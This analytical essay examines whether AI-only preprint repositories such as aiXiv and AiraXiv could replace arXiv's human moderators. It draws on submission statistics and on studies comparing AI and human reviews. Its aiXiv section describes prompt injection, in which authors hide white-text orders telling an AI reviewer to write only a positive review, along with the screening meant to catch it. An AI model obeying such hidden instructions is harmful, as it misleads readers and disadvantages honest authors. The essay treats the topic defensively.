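# Whether AI-only preprint repositories could replace human vetting

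## What preprint repositories check and why human checking is short

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before any journal or conference has reviewed it. They upload it to a preprint repository, an archive that anyone can read for free. The best known is arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991. It holds more than three million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and five other subject areas. In July 2026 it became an independent nonprofit after decades at Cornell University. Other repositories include bioRxiv for biology and the much smaller engrXiv for engineering.

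Every repository needs vetting, meaning checks that determine which papers it posts. On arXiv, volunteer experts make the decision. A few newer repositories let AI systems decide without requiring a person's approval. Arguments for these AI-only repositories usually start with a shortage of human checkers, because papers arrive faster than people can look at them. How severe the shortage is depends on what people are supposed to check, which is less than many readers assume.

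### What moderation covers

Moderation is the check a repository makes before posting a paper. It covers scope, form, safety and a basic scholarly standard, but not correctness in depth. Peer review is slower. Experts in the paper's field assess its soundness and importance, usually for a journal or conference, and send the authors written reports. Moderators at arXiv send no reports. Licia Verde, who chairs arXiv's Science Advisory Council, told Physics Today (2026) that a submission has to be "something that an editor of a journal would send to a referee", which suggests that moderators check roughly whether a paper is ready for peer review.

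A reader can therefore learn fairly little about whether a paper's results are right from its presence on arXiv. The listing does establish a date, which is useful when two groups dispute who was first. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, arXiv assigns the permanent identifier only when it announces the paper, and nobody can back-date it. arXiv offers papers without warranty and holds every named author responsible for the whole text, including any part that a language model wrote.

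A repository makes a false acceptance when it posts a paper that its own standard should have excluded, and a false rejection when it refuses a paper that meets that standard. If a posted paper has a mistaken lemma on page 30, arXiv has not made a false acceptance, because it doesn't promise to look for such mistakes. An AI system that replaced arXiv's moderators would have to do as well as an expert who looks at each paper briefly, which is a much lower standard than doing as well as a referee. A repository that promises its readers more than arXiv does would have to meet a higher standard.

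### From upload to announcement

Until recently, a doctoral student needed only an academic email address to qualify to submit her first paper to arXiv. Since January 2026, she has also needed an endorsement from an existing arXiv author, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. The endorsement is for the student, and her paper has not been checked at this stage.

She then uploads her files, which must meet arXiv's format requirements and, since February 2026, include a full English version. Ralph Wijers, the astrophysicist who then chaired arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council, explained the language rule to Physics Today by saying that moderators cannot judge papers they cannot read.

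Software checks submissions first. Ginsparg has worked for years on automating arXiv's quality control, and arXiv thanked him for this work in its report *2020 update* (2020). Outsiders know only partly how the software works. A contact inside arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak (2026, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*) that the filter separating review articles from other papers uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator makes the final decision on any paper it flags.

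The moderator is a volunteer with a doctorate or equivalent in the field, who can let the paper through, move it to a more suitable category, hold it, or decline it. Grounds for declining include careless preparation, plagiarism, a lack of original or substantive research, and a subject that arXiv does not cover. When Wijers moderated high-energy astrophysics, he spent about 30 seconds on each paper because he could spare no more than half an hour a day.

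If the moderator declines the paper, the student can appeal, though arXiv may first ask her to get it accepted by a conventional journal. The chair of the subject section checks whether the moderator followed procedure but seldom overrules a judgement of content. The outcome is final and comes without feedback. If the moderator accepts the paper, arXiv announces it and it enters the permanent record. A false acceptance is rather hard to undo. arXiv can later withdraw the paper for breaking policy, but it considers a request to remove it entirely only if the submitter had no legal right to license the work.

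### Three degrees of automation

AI can take part in this process to different degrees. In the most limited arrangement, it flags a paper or proposes a category, and nothing happens until a person agrees. arXiv works this way, at least for the papers its filters flag. A repository can instead let AI decide and have a person hear appeals, so the decision takes effect at once and a human reviews it only if someone complains. Or AI can decide alone, with no appeal to a human. Repositories of the last two kinds are AI-only, since no person has to approve the decision.

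Keeping a person for appeals protects against false rejections much better than against false acceptances. Authors have every reason to complain when the system refuses a sound paper, but no reason to complain when it posts a worthless one. Readers will therefore have to find most false acceptances themselves.

### Submissions since 2016

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, a record, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers. The figures come from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of new limits on submitters. Monthly volume took eight years to double and then doubled again, near enough, in two.

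Boboris attributes part of the recent increase to AI tools that make some aspects of research faster and easier. There used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and moderators could spot anyone far above it. Other repositories have had similar trouble. The engrXiv *wrap of 2025* (2025) describes an influx of plausible but empty technical papers that led the repository to decline roughly half of all submissions.

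### The 2025 rule on reviews and position papers

arXiv's first large response concerned particular kinds of paper. On October 31, 2025 it announced that authors in computer science could post review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them, and that they would have to supply proof. A review article surveys existing work, and a position paper argues for a view. As The Decoder, a news site on AI, reported, arXiv said that such papers had once been rare and good, but that AI had made them easy to mass-produce and many now amounted to little more than an annotated bibliography. arXiv also maintained that the rule was not new. These papers had never been on its list of accepted content, and moderators had let them in at their discretion. In effect arXiv handed one class of papers over to other people's peer review, because it lacked the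 resources to judge their quality itself.

The announcement included no data, so Elazar and Antoniak gathered their own. They sampled up to 500 arXiv papers a month from 2020 to 2025 in each of four fields, and used a language model to classify each paper as a review (including surveys and position papers) or not. On 140 papers they had labelled by hand, the model reached an F1 score of 92 percent, a measure that combines the share of its "review" labels that were correct with the share of actual reviews it found.

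They then applied two detectors of machine-written text to the titles and abstracts. Pangram, a commercial product, gives a verdict on each document. The Alpha estimator gives no verdict on single papers, and instead uses the frequency of certain adjectives to estimate what fraction of a whole batch came from a language model. Papers from 2020 to 2022 served as a control, since people must have written nearly all of them. Pangram flagged none of these. Alpha wrongly attributed 13.1 percent of the reviews and 1.9 percent of the other papers to a model, so the researchers corrected its later estimates with a standard formula:

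p_adjusted = (p − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

Here p is the raw estimate and FPR is the false positive rate from the control years. This version of the formula assumes that the detector flags every machine-written paper.

The rates support arXiv. For computer science in 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3 percent of reviews and 23.3 percent of other papers, and the corrected Alpha estimates were 28.2 and 18.9 percent. But most of the machine-written papers were not reviews, because reviews made up only about 12,000 of some 154,000 computer-science papers that year. Elazar and Antoniak estimate about 4,800 machine-written reviews and 26,800 other machine-written papers using Pangram, and about 3,400 and 26,700 using Alpha. (The Pangram totals don't quite match the Pangram percentages, which would give about 5,300 and 33,000, but the ratio stays near six to one.) Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes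 little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data allow. Elazar and Antoniak note that they could study only papers arXiv had posted, and that their requests for data on refused submissions were unsuccessful. If moderators were already rejecting many poor reviews before October 2025, that work took up their time but doesn't appear in the sample. A machine-written abstract is also weak evidence of a worthless paper. Of the computer-science papers whose abstracts Pangram flagged, it also flagged the full text of only 57.9 percent, which is consistent with many authors using a model to polish the summary of a paper they wrote themselves. Still, the counts show that by 2025 machine-written text had spread well beyond reviews, so a rule about reviews would leave most of it in place.

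The rule also affected some fields more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2 percent of the sampled papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category and 2.4 percent in Computer Vision. Elazar and Antoniak call this censorship, which seems too strong because authors can still post a paper after a journal or conference accepts it. But authors who have to wait lose the early circulation that makes a preprint worth posting.

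### The 2026 cap

The second response, a cap on submissions, applies to every field. Since October 1, 2026, a submitter may send arXiv no more than two new papers in a calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at any time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice for authors with advanced AI tools and improves its own moderation tools and procedures. Moderators could already limit individual submitters at their own discretion. In May, arXiv had also announced a one-year suspension for submitting unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" to impose this penalty.

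Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist who now chairs the Editorial Advisory Council, justified the cap as a matter of fairness. In a statement quoted by Gault, he said that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv also complained of thin papers on narrow questions, single studies split into several articles, and dense AI-written texts.

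The detailed rules follow from the aim of rationing moderators' attention. According to the Russian news outlet The Insider, declined papers count towards the monthly limit of two, because a moderator has still spent time on them, while papers that an author deletes before announcement do not. A paper held over from the previous month does not count towards the new month's limit. Revisions have a separate limit of one a week, which applies after the fifth version. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, and telescoper (2026), an astrophysicist's blog, predicts that large collaborations will get round the cap by taking turns to upload.

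The cap's effect depends on how concentrated submissions are among submitters. At two papers each, 40,363 papers in a month would require at least 20,182 submitters. If September's papers came from many more people than that, each sending one or two, the cap would remove very few papers. Dietterich's account implies heavier concentration, though his statement gives no figure. The cap also applies regardless of quality, so it holds back a productive group with three good papers but not someone who sends two bad ones every month.

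### How much time moderators have

The *2020 update* put the number of arXiv moderators at 180, and arXiv's own figure for 2023 was 205. Invest in Open Infrastructure, a nonprofit that catalogues research services, lists "200+", and Physics Today reported some 300 in January 2026. The table below uses 205 as the middle case, 170 as the pessimistic one and 300 as the generous one. It spreads the 40,363 submissions of September 2026 evenly and assumes five minutes a paper, enough to read the abstract and look over the figures and references. The last two columns assume that software flags one paper in five and moderators open only those.

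| Moderators | Papers each per month | Hours each | Flagged papers each | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 237 | 20 | 47 | 4 |
| 205 | 197 | 16 | 39 | 3 |
| 300 | 135 | 11 | 27 | 2 |

Wijers's limit of half an hour a day comes to about ten hours in a month of twenty working days. If moderators spend five minutes on every paper, even the generous case exceeds that limit. But at his old pace of 30 seconds a paper, the pessimistic case takes only two hours a month, so there is hardly a shortage.

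The shortage depends at least as much on minutes per paper as on the number of papers. A 30-second look is enough when bad papers are easy to spot. The team at engrXiv found that AI-written submissions had become "coherent enough to pass a casual glance", so it had to evaluate papers more aggressively. If a moderator now needs five minutes instead of 30 seconds, the work per paper has grown tenfold and, because submissions have doubled since 2024, the total work has grown about twentyfold. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published timings for arXiv's moderators beyond recollections like Wijers's, but no plausible recruitment drive would keep up with growth on that scale.

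Some moderators may also have a much heavier load than the average. The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years while other sections doubled, so a moderator in artificial intelligence may face several times the load in the table. Gault gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole, which cannot be right, because Elazar and Antoniak count about 104,000 computer-science papers in 2024, and six times that monthly rate would exceed everything arXiv now receives. The table does not include support tickets.

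Flagging makes the hours manageable in every row, which is why it appeals to an overstretched repository. All of the time saved comes from papers that moderators do not open, about 32,000 a month in this example. arXiv's stated policy is that moderators evaluate each submission. If a repository relied fully on flagging, a person would decide on only the flagged fifth of papers, and the rest would be posted because the filter had not flagged them.

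## How an AI-only repository decides what to post

Five language models vote on each submission to aiXiv, a repository for research by both people and AI systems, and no person has to confirm the result. On arXiv, by contrast, software can flag a paper, but a volunteer makes the decision. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *aiXiv*, describe each step between upload and posting and reprint the prompts (written instructions) that the models receive for reviewing and voting, so outsiders know more about how aiXiv screens submissions than about arXiv's filters.

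### Submission and screening

A submission to aiXiv can be a finished paper or a proposal, which sets out a problem, a method and experiments that nobody has run yet. People and agents can both submit. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own, and they connect to aiXiv through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking language models to outside services. The procedure has no equivalent of arXiv's endorsement of new authors, so the later steps rely almost entirely on the file itself.

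aiXiv then screens the file for prompt injection, in which an author hides instructions to the AI reviewer inside the paper. White text on a white page is the simplest method. A person sees nothing, while a language model reads an order to write only a positive review.

The screening software extracts the text along with its font sizes, colours and positions. It then applies fixed rules to detect known phrases, white text and invisible characters. If a rule is triggered, a language model checks whether the suspicious passage fits its context and whether the document contains instructions hidden in another language. The software turns these findings into a risk score and holds the paper back if the score exceeds a threshold. If an attack triggers none of the rules, the language model doesn't check the paper, which goes straight to the reviewers.

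Zhang and colleagues tested the screen on 105 computer-science papers from arXiv, after planting attacks in 36 of them. It classified 84.8 percent correctly, making 16 mistakes. A screen that let everything through would have scored 65.7 percent on the same papers. The published figure doesn't separate false alarms, which only delay honest authors, from missed attacks, which let dishonest authors instruct the reviewers. Three quarters of the planted attacks used white text, file metadata or invisible characters. Only about one paper carried what the researchers call a contextual attack, so the test can hardly measure how well the screen catches manipulation that leaves no technical trace. They also report 87.9 percent accuracy on suspicious real-world papers, but not how many they tested.

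### Review with retrieved literature

In the simpler of aiXiv's two review modes, one model receives the paper together with related work from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic literature. The model comments on strengths and weaknesses and suggests improvements, but gives no verdict. The related work should keep the model from praising an old idea as new, if the search finds the right papers.

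In the other mode, one model acts as editor. It identifies the paper's subfields and writes instructions for three to five specialist reviewers in each, whose reports are combined into a single decision letter. The prompts cut the submission to 3,000 tokens for the editor and 8,000 for each reviewer. Since 8,000 tokens is roughly 6,000 English words, a reviewer would almost certainly not see a mistaken lemma on page 30.

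Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models could judge quality by giving them pairs of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR had accepted one paper in each pair and rejected the other, and the model had to pick the accepted one, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers excluded borderline papers, those with average scores between 5 and 6. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4 with retrieved literature, chose correctly on 81.7 percent of 235 pairs from 2024 and 79.8 percent of 163 pairs from 2025.

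Retrieval helped less consistently than the design assumes. On the 2025 pairs, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by about ten points and those of two weaker models by about seven, made no difference to GPT-4.1, and lowered the other three models' scores by two to four points. On a similar test with 500 pairs of proposals, the paper's text reports 77 percent accuracy for GPT-4.1 with retrieved literature. However, the results table lists 69.7 percent with the literature and 75.1 percent without it, so retrieval seems to have reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy.

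These tests also involve comparing papers, which is easier than what a repository has to do: decide whether a single paper is good enough to post. A model could rank papers well and still accept far too many or far too few.

### Revision and second review

The author, or the author's agent, can revise the paper in response to the comments and resubmit it with a letter explaining the changes. aiXiv then reviews the paper again, and can also have a model compare the two versions. Zhang and colleagues describe no limit on the number of attempts.

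They tested this loop on 84 proposals and 10 papers about machine learning, all from an automated research program called The AI Scientist. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each original with its revision. For the papers without a response letter, Claude chose the revision 90 percent of the time and Gemini 95 percent, averaged over both orders of presentation. Claude chose all ten revisions when the original came first, but only eight when the revision came first.

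With the letter attached, both models preferred the revision every time. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that exchanges between reviewer and author are valuable. But a letter only describes changes to a paper and doesn't improve the paper, so the extra votes may come from models believing what the author told them. (The researchers note that such letters can sway human reviewers too.)

The preference for revisions is weak evidence of better science, because other language models will probably rate a revision highly if it follows a language model's suggestions, whether or not it fixes anything important. Even surface errors can remain. One of the refined papers that Zhang and colleagues reprint as a success, on a method for generating data, has a sentence in its introduction that breaks off after the words "up to 12.8".

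### The vote

Finally, five models each vote to accept or reject, and a paper needs three acceptances. The table shows the votes on the ten test papers before and after revision.

| Model | Originals accepted | Revisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 |
| Panel (three of five) | 1 | 7 |

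On the revised papers, DeepSeek V3 accepted everything and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nothing, so a paper needed votes from two of the other three models. Since Gemini accepted only two papers, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 must have agreed on at least five of the seven that got in. Zhang and colleagues used five models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias, but the outcome depended mostly on two models from the same company, OpenAI. GPT-4o had also done little better than chance on the 2024 conference pairs, picking the accepted paper 51 percent of the time.

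DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had been similarly accurate at picking the stronger paper in those pairs, at 71 and 77 percent without retrieved literature, but they applied very different standards for acceptance.

aiXiv's standard for accepting papers is unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe a lenient one, just below that of a typical workshop, a small meeting that is easier to get into than a main conference. But the voting prompt they reprint asks for "the highest academic standards" and tells the models to accept only papers with convincing merits in every major area. Nobody can count aiXiv's false acceptances until it settles on one of these standards.

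The tests didn't examine whether the accepted papers were true. Nobody reran the experiments in the seven papers, and no human experts judged which of the ten deserved to get in. The voting prompt tells the models to reject fabricated data, but it supplies only the text of the paper and, where available, related literature. A model might notice numbers that contradict each other, but it couldn't tell that a consistent table of results came from an experiment that never took place.

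The sample is also very small. Seven acceptances out of ten are consistent with a long-run rate from about 35 to 93 percent. The test included no human-written papers and no deliberately false ones. All five models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may well vote more sensibly, but they would still judge experiments from a description.

A paper that wins the vote appears as "Provisionally Accepted" and can move up to "Accepted" once enough outside reviewers, human or AI, have assessed it. In December 2025, the Open Access Tracking Project's *aiXiv* (2025) entry quoted the site's description of itself as an "AI- or human-peer-reviewed preprint archive". AI review and human review offer quite different kinds of assurance, so a reader would need to know which one a given paper had received.

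### AiraXiv and filtering for readers

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* that a repository can do without most vetting before posting. On their platform, AiraXiv, authors decide when a paper is ready, and AI helps readers decide whether to read it. The main automatic check is a safety screen, which may reject malicious, manipulative or biased content. Each paper's page has a short summary of its contributions, AI reviews, related work suggestions and a comment thread.

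AiraXiv's own reviewer runs five literature searches, collects up to 20 candidate papers and keeps at most ten that are relevant enough. It writes detailed summaries of the best five and uses abstracts for the rest. It then scores the submission on seven dimensions, including soundness, originality and how well the evidence supports the claims. Pan and colleagues present the scores as advice. An author who gets a poor score can revise the paper or leave it up unchanged.

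AiraXiv sets no standard of quality for posting, so posting a worthless but harmless paper is not a mistake there. The equivalent error is a misleading score, which sends readers to a bad paper or away from a good one. A misleading score is easier to correct than a mistaken refusal, because the paper stays public and later readers can disagree with the score. But a score only protects readers who see it. Of the 13 tools AiraXiv gives agents, one fetches a paper's text and another fetches its reviews, so an agent can easily read a paper without seeing any warning.

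Filtering has an advantage for papers that a gate would tend to keep out. Pan and colleagues invite negative results, reproducibility studies, and the kind of AI-written surveys and position papers that led arXiv to tighten its rules. They argue that publishing failures saves others from repeating them, which matters more when machines can try thousands of ideas.

The largest test of AiraXiv was the first International Conference on AI Scientists in 2025, for which the organisers restored human vetting. Three AI reviewers assessed each of the 114 submissions, and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 26 of the 82 AI-generated papers and 16 of the 32 human-written ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that AiraXiv worked as an active quality filter, although human experts chose which papers to accept.

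In the test, the correlation between the AI scores and the experts' decisions was 0.43. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher AI score than a randomly chosen rejected one 78 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues don't say whether the experts saw the AI scores before they decided. If they did, part of the agreement may come from experts following the scores.

Speed was a clearer benefit. AI reviews took 10.3 hours on average, and authors updated about 19 percent of submissions during the short conference window. The new versions generally got better AI scores, but this evidence has the same weakness as aiXiv's comparison of revisions, because AI reviewers scored changes that authors had made in response to AI reviews.

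### Smaller platforms

Several smaller sites also take AI-generated papers. One of them, AIxiv, is separate from the similarly named aiXiv. GPT-4o can review any article on AIxiv, and the review stays attached permanently as a first pass for readers. The site says that AI review flags fabricated results and invented citations, but it doesn't report how often this works or describe any rule that a bad review blocks a paper. Another site, AutoXiv, provides a summary by the language model Claude and requires a link to a fixed version of public code. The link shows that the code exists, but not that it produces the paper's results.

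JAIGP, the Journal for AI Generated Papers, accepts AI-written work but isn't an AI-only repository, because people help vet the papers. Each paper goes through AI screening, endorsement, an AI review by an outside service and then human peer review before acceptance.

The remaining platforms exist mainly for agents. *AgentRxiv* (2025), a paper by Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor, describes a shared server where automated laboratories upload reports and retrieve one another's. It is more a research framework than a public archive. Schmidgall and Moor wanted to know whether agents do better when they can build on earlier work, and found that agents with access to their own earlier research did. According to martinreviewer3 in *clawxiv-api*, clawXiv is a preprint server for AI research agents, each of which identifies itself with a secret access key. Anyone with the key can act as that agent,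 and the key alone doesn't show which person, if any, is behind it. AI-Archive relies on reputation, which agents earn by publishing research and reviewing papers.

| Platform | What a paper needs | What the AI review or summary does |
|---|---|---|
| aiXiv | Three of five AI votes | Blocks posting |
| AiraXiv | To pass a safety screen | Advises authors and readers |
| JAIGP | To pass AI and human review | Comes before human review |
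| AIxiv | A PDF | Annotates the paper |
| AutoXiv | A PDF and a public code link | Summarises the paper |

Outsiders can't easily tell how many papers most of these sites hold or how active they still are. Library Learning Space (2025), a news site for librarians, reported that aiXiv hosted a few dozen papers and proposals after an update in mid-November 2025. If that meant 50, one person spending five minutes on each could have looked at them all in about four hours. At that size, aiXiv had not yet faced a shortage of human checkers.

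### The designers' case

Zhang and colleagues argue that good research by AI systems has no suitable outlet, because journals can't expand human review fast enough and are reluctant to take AI-generated papers, while existing preprint repositories check too little. The number of papers AI systems can produce makes the problem more urgent. Pan and colleagues cite one automated system that can produce more than 100 papers in about ten days, and human reviewers could not keep up with many such systems.

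Library Learning Space quotes Guowei Huang, one of aiXiv's creators and a doctoral candidate at the University of Manchester, as saying, "We should only care about quality—not who produced it." This principle works well when readers can check quality from the paper itself, as they can with a short proof.

An experimental paper is different because it reports events that the reader didn't see, so information about the author is useful evidence. A named researcher usually has a laboratory, colleagues who might notice if an experiment never happened, and a career to lose. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv has asked how a site like aiXiv can confirm that the research is real. The published procedure can't confirm this, since its models compare a text with other texts. Zhang and colleagues partly concede the problem. They warn that AI systems produce fluent falsehoods, and they want readers to treat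 AI-generated output as a preliminary draft that still needs verification.

In *Why I Made a Journal for AI-Generated Papers*, JAIGP founder César Hidalgo argues that researchers already use AI heavily and often hide it, so machine-written and human-written work get mixed together. A dedicated venue lets them be open about it. This seems a good reason for a separate place to post AI-generated papers, and it doesn't depend on accurate screening. But it gives no reason to let AI choose which papers to post, and Hidalgo's journal still uses human reviewers.

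### What people still do

People still make many of the important decisions on AI-only platforms, but they make them in advance and for every paper at once. The aiXiv team chose the five models, set the three-vote majority and wrote the prompts. In one prompt, they instruct the model that combines the reviews not to accept every submission and to give lower scores when in doubt. A small change to that instruction could change the outcome for many papers without anyone having looked at them. At JAIGP, according to Hidalgo, members vote each month on the rules, such as how many endorsements a paper needs and how many failed attempts lead to a ban.

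Someone also has to act when a bad paper gets through. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a procedure for removing one, although they plan a policy on users' responsibilities and legal liabilities. Pan and colleagues expect AiraXiv to need moderation against coordinated abuse and plan to add more human oversight. AiraXiv also keeps immutable records of each paper's versions, which help readers trace changes but could make a dangerous paper harder to remove.

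Running the models also costs money. In aiXiv's fuller review mode, a paper that spans two subfields would need one editor, six to ten reviewers, one model to combine the reports and five voters. That is 13 to 17 model calls, or 26 to 34 if the author revises once, not counting the screen for hidden instructions. At arXiv's volume for September 2026, this would come to 1.0 to 1.4 million calls a month. At an illustrative ten cents a call, the monthly bill would be $105,000 to $137,000. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, so a repository that replaced them this way would take on a new expense.

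## How AI reviews compare with human reviews

Whether the models are worth that expense depends on how well they review, which studies measure in three ways. Some test whether a review is useful, usually to an author revising the paper. Others test whether its claims about the paper are correct. A few test whether its verdict, meaning its score or its vote to accept, picks out good papers. A reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, someone who finds twelve real weaknesses in every paper is a great help to authors, but if he recommends rejecting every paper, his verdicts don't separate the good ones from the bad.

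A repository that lets AI decide what to post needs accurate verdicts above all, because only the verdict keeps a bad paper out. Most of the evidence in favour of AI reviewers instead concerns the usefulness and correctness of their comments, which may help authors improve their papers.

### Usefulness

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard study, has the strongest result for AI reviewers so far. It compared human and AI reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that gives university faculty outside comments on a draft before they send it to a journal. rapidPeer chooses experts from other institutions, pays them well, and asks for at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The study therefore compared the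 AI reviews with much better human reviews than most journals get from unpaid volunteers.

Ten of the papers had two human reviewers, which made 134 human reviews in all. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the first, it received the anonymous manuscript and the same instructions as the human reviewers, and it had no tools. In the second, it had a prompt designed for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

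GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews in each pair without being told which was which. It ranked the AI review higher in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that an AI model had written any of the reviews. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87 percent. AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, which Times Higher Education lists as sources, weaknesses, methods, theory and ideas, framing, communication, and figures and tables.

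The editors' figure is imprecise. Even if the 30 judgments had been independent, 26 would be consistent with a true rate of about 69 to 96 percent, and three judgments of the same pair are not independent. Still, even 69 percent would be a clear preference for AI. King and Worthington had no obvious reason to want this result. King told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer, which their institute created, will now have to change what it does.

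### Whether the judges just preferred AI writing

Language models can prefer text that other language models wrote, so a perfect score from an AI judge is weak evidence by itself. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company partly for this reason. To test whether style fully explained the AI's advantage, they also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and ran the comparison again. Turner reports that the advantage remained, and that it also remained when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length.

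The political scientist Musgrave criticised the study in his newsletter, arguing partly that it had no placebo test to separate form from substance. His other objections are harder to dismiss, but this one seems mistaken, because even the first version of the paper, which King and Worthington dated October 22, describes the rewriting test.

One objection to the overall ranking is that the judges saw only the reviews, not the papers, so they couldn't know whether a confident criticism described something that was really in the manuscript. King and Worthington separately checked each review's claims against the manuscript. They found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources. This answers much of the objection, although a correct claim can still be unimportant.

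Musgrave also argues that the study rewarded reviews for covering a list of topics, whereas a good human reviewer finds the few points that matter most and helps an editor reach a decision. If AI reviews mention everything on the list and human reviews concentrate on three large problems, the AI reviews will score higher on most of the list. Rewriting a human review in AI style doesn't fix this, because the rewritten review still covers the same topics. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports a related complaint from other readers, that an AI model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, though King and Worthington did ask experts to check them.

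How much comprehensiveness matters depends on the purpose of the review. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, so it is fair to reward that in its reviews. But a moderator needs to notice a problem that makes a paper unfit to post, and gets little benefit from a list of suggestions about figures.

Erz also relays doubts that the papers were almost all quantitative and that the former editors may have known little about the papers' subjects. King and Worthington say the sample included purely qualitative studies. A judge from outside the field can tell whether a review is clear and thorough, but probably wouldn't notice if it left out a well-known problem with the method.

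Musgrave found AI reviewing useful. He gave the paper to Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the one in the study, and it produced a critical report that confirmed and extended his view. He still concluded that such reports should not replace human judgement.

King and Worthington didn't measure whether papers improved after authors followed the reviews, or what would happen to research as a whole if journals switched to AI. They didn't compare verdicts either. rapidPeer tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, so the study can't show whether Claude would have accepted the right papers. They propose that journals drop routine human reviews but still have an editor make the decision.

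### Trials at journals and conferences

King and Worthington summarise two other comparisons, which used manuscripts submitted to journals and had opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, a general medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

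These results don't necessarily conflict, because one study looked at what the reviewers noticed and the other asked editors how good the reviews were. A fluent report that makes a few familiar points well could score poorly on the first measure but highly on the second. The studies also used different journals and sets of models, so neither gives a general ranking of AI and human reviewers.

The largest use of AI reviews so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. That is more than half the number of submissions arXiv received in September 2026, so a large organisation can evidently produce AI reviews at close to a repository's scale. At AAAI-26, however, human reviewers could correct or ignore an AI review that was wrong, and an AI-only repository would have nobody to do that.

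### Correctness, one criticism at a time

A rating of a whole review can hide whether its individual criticisms are correct. Two reviews may look equally good to an editor even if one raises four real problems and the other misreads the paper four times in good prose. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore split reviews into single criticisms and asked scientists from the reviewed papers' subfields to rate each one.

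The study used 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. Each paper's pre-review manuscript and referees' reports were public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts and could also open the supplementary files and any code. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, about nine and a half minutes on each.

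The scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps:

1. They decided whether it was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly.
2. If it was correct, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant.
3. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

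An AI reviewer with access to a paper's code can read it more closely than most human referees have time to. For example, a paper on molecular simulation described a method that adds training examples as it runs. The AI reviewer read the code and argued that a central calculation could fail once some examples became nearly identical, because the program passed the resulting matrix to a standard solver without any safeguard.

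On the combined measure, 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated human, and all three beat the lowest-rated human on every measure. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but they matched or beat that reviewer on the combined measure because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

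Two features of the study's design probably helped the models. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, so they could include only their best ones. They averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8 and included small points that a referee might add in passing. The models also had to support each criticism with quotations, which gave them an advantage when the scientists judged the evidence.

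A later comparison of three automated reviewing services shows the effect of length. It used PeerReview Bench, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from these ratings and that applies the scientists' criteria automatically. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) published the results for 78 papers. One of the services, CMU Paper Reviewer, is the team's own. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

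| Service | Criticisms per review | Share that passed | Passing criticisms per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 |

The service with the highest success rate gave authors the fewest good points. An author might prefer the longest review and ignore its eight or so bad points. But a repository that blocks a paper over one serious criticism would do much better with the short, accurate review. The same difference appears when whole reviews are compared instead of single criticisms. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on only 48.6 percent of papers.

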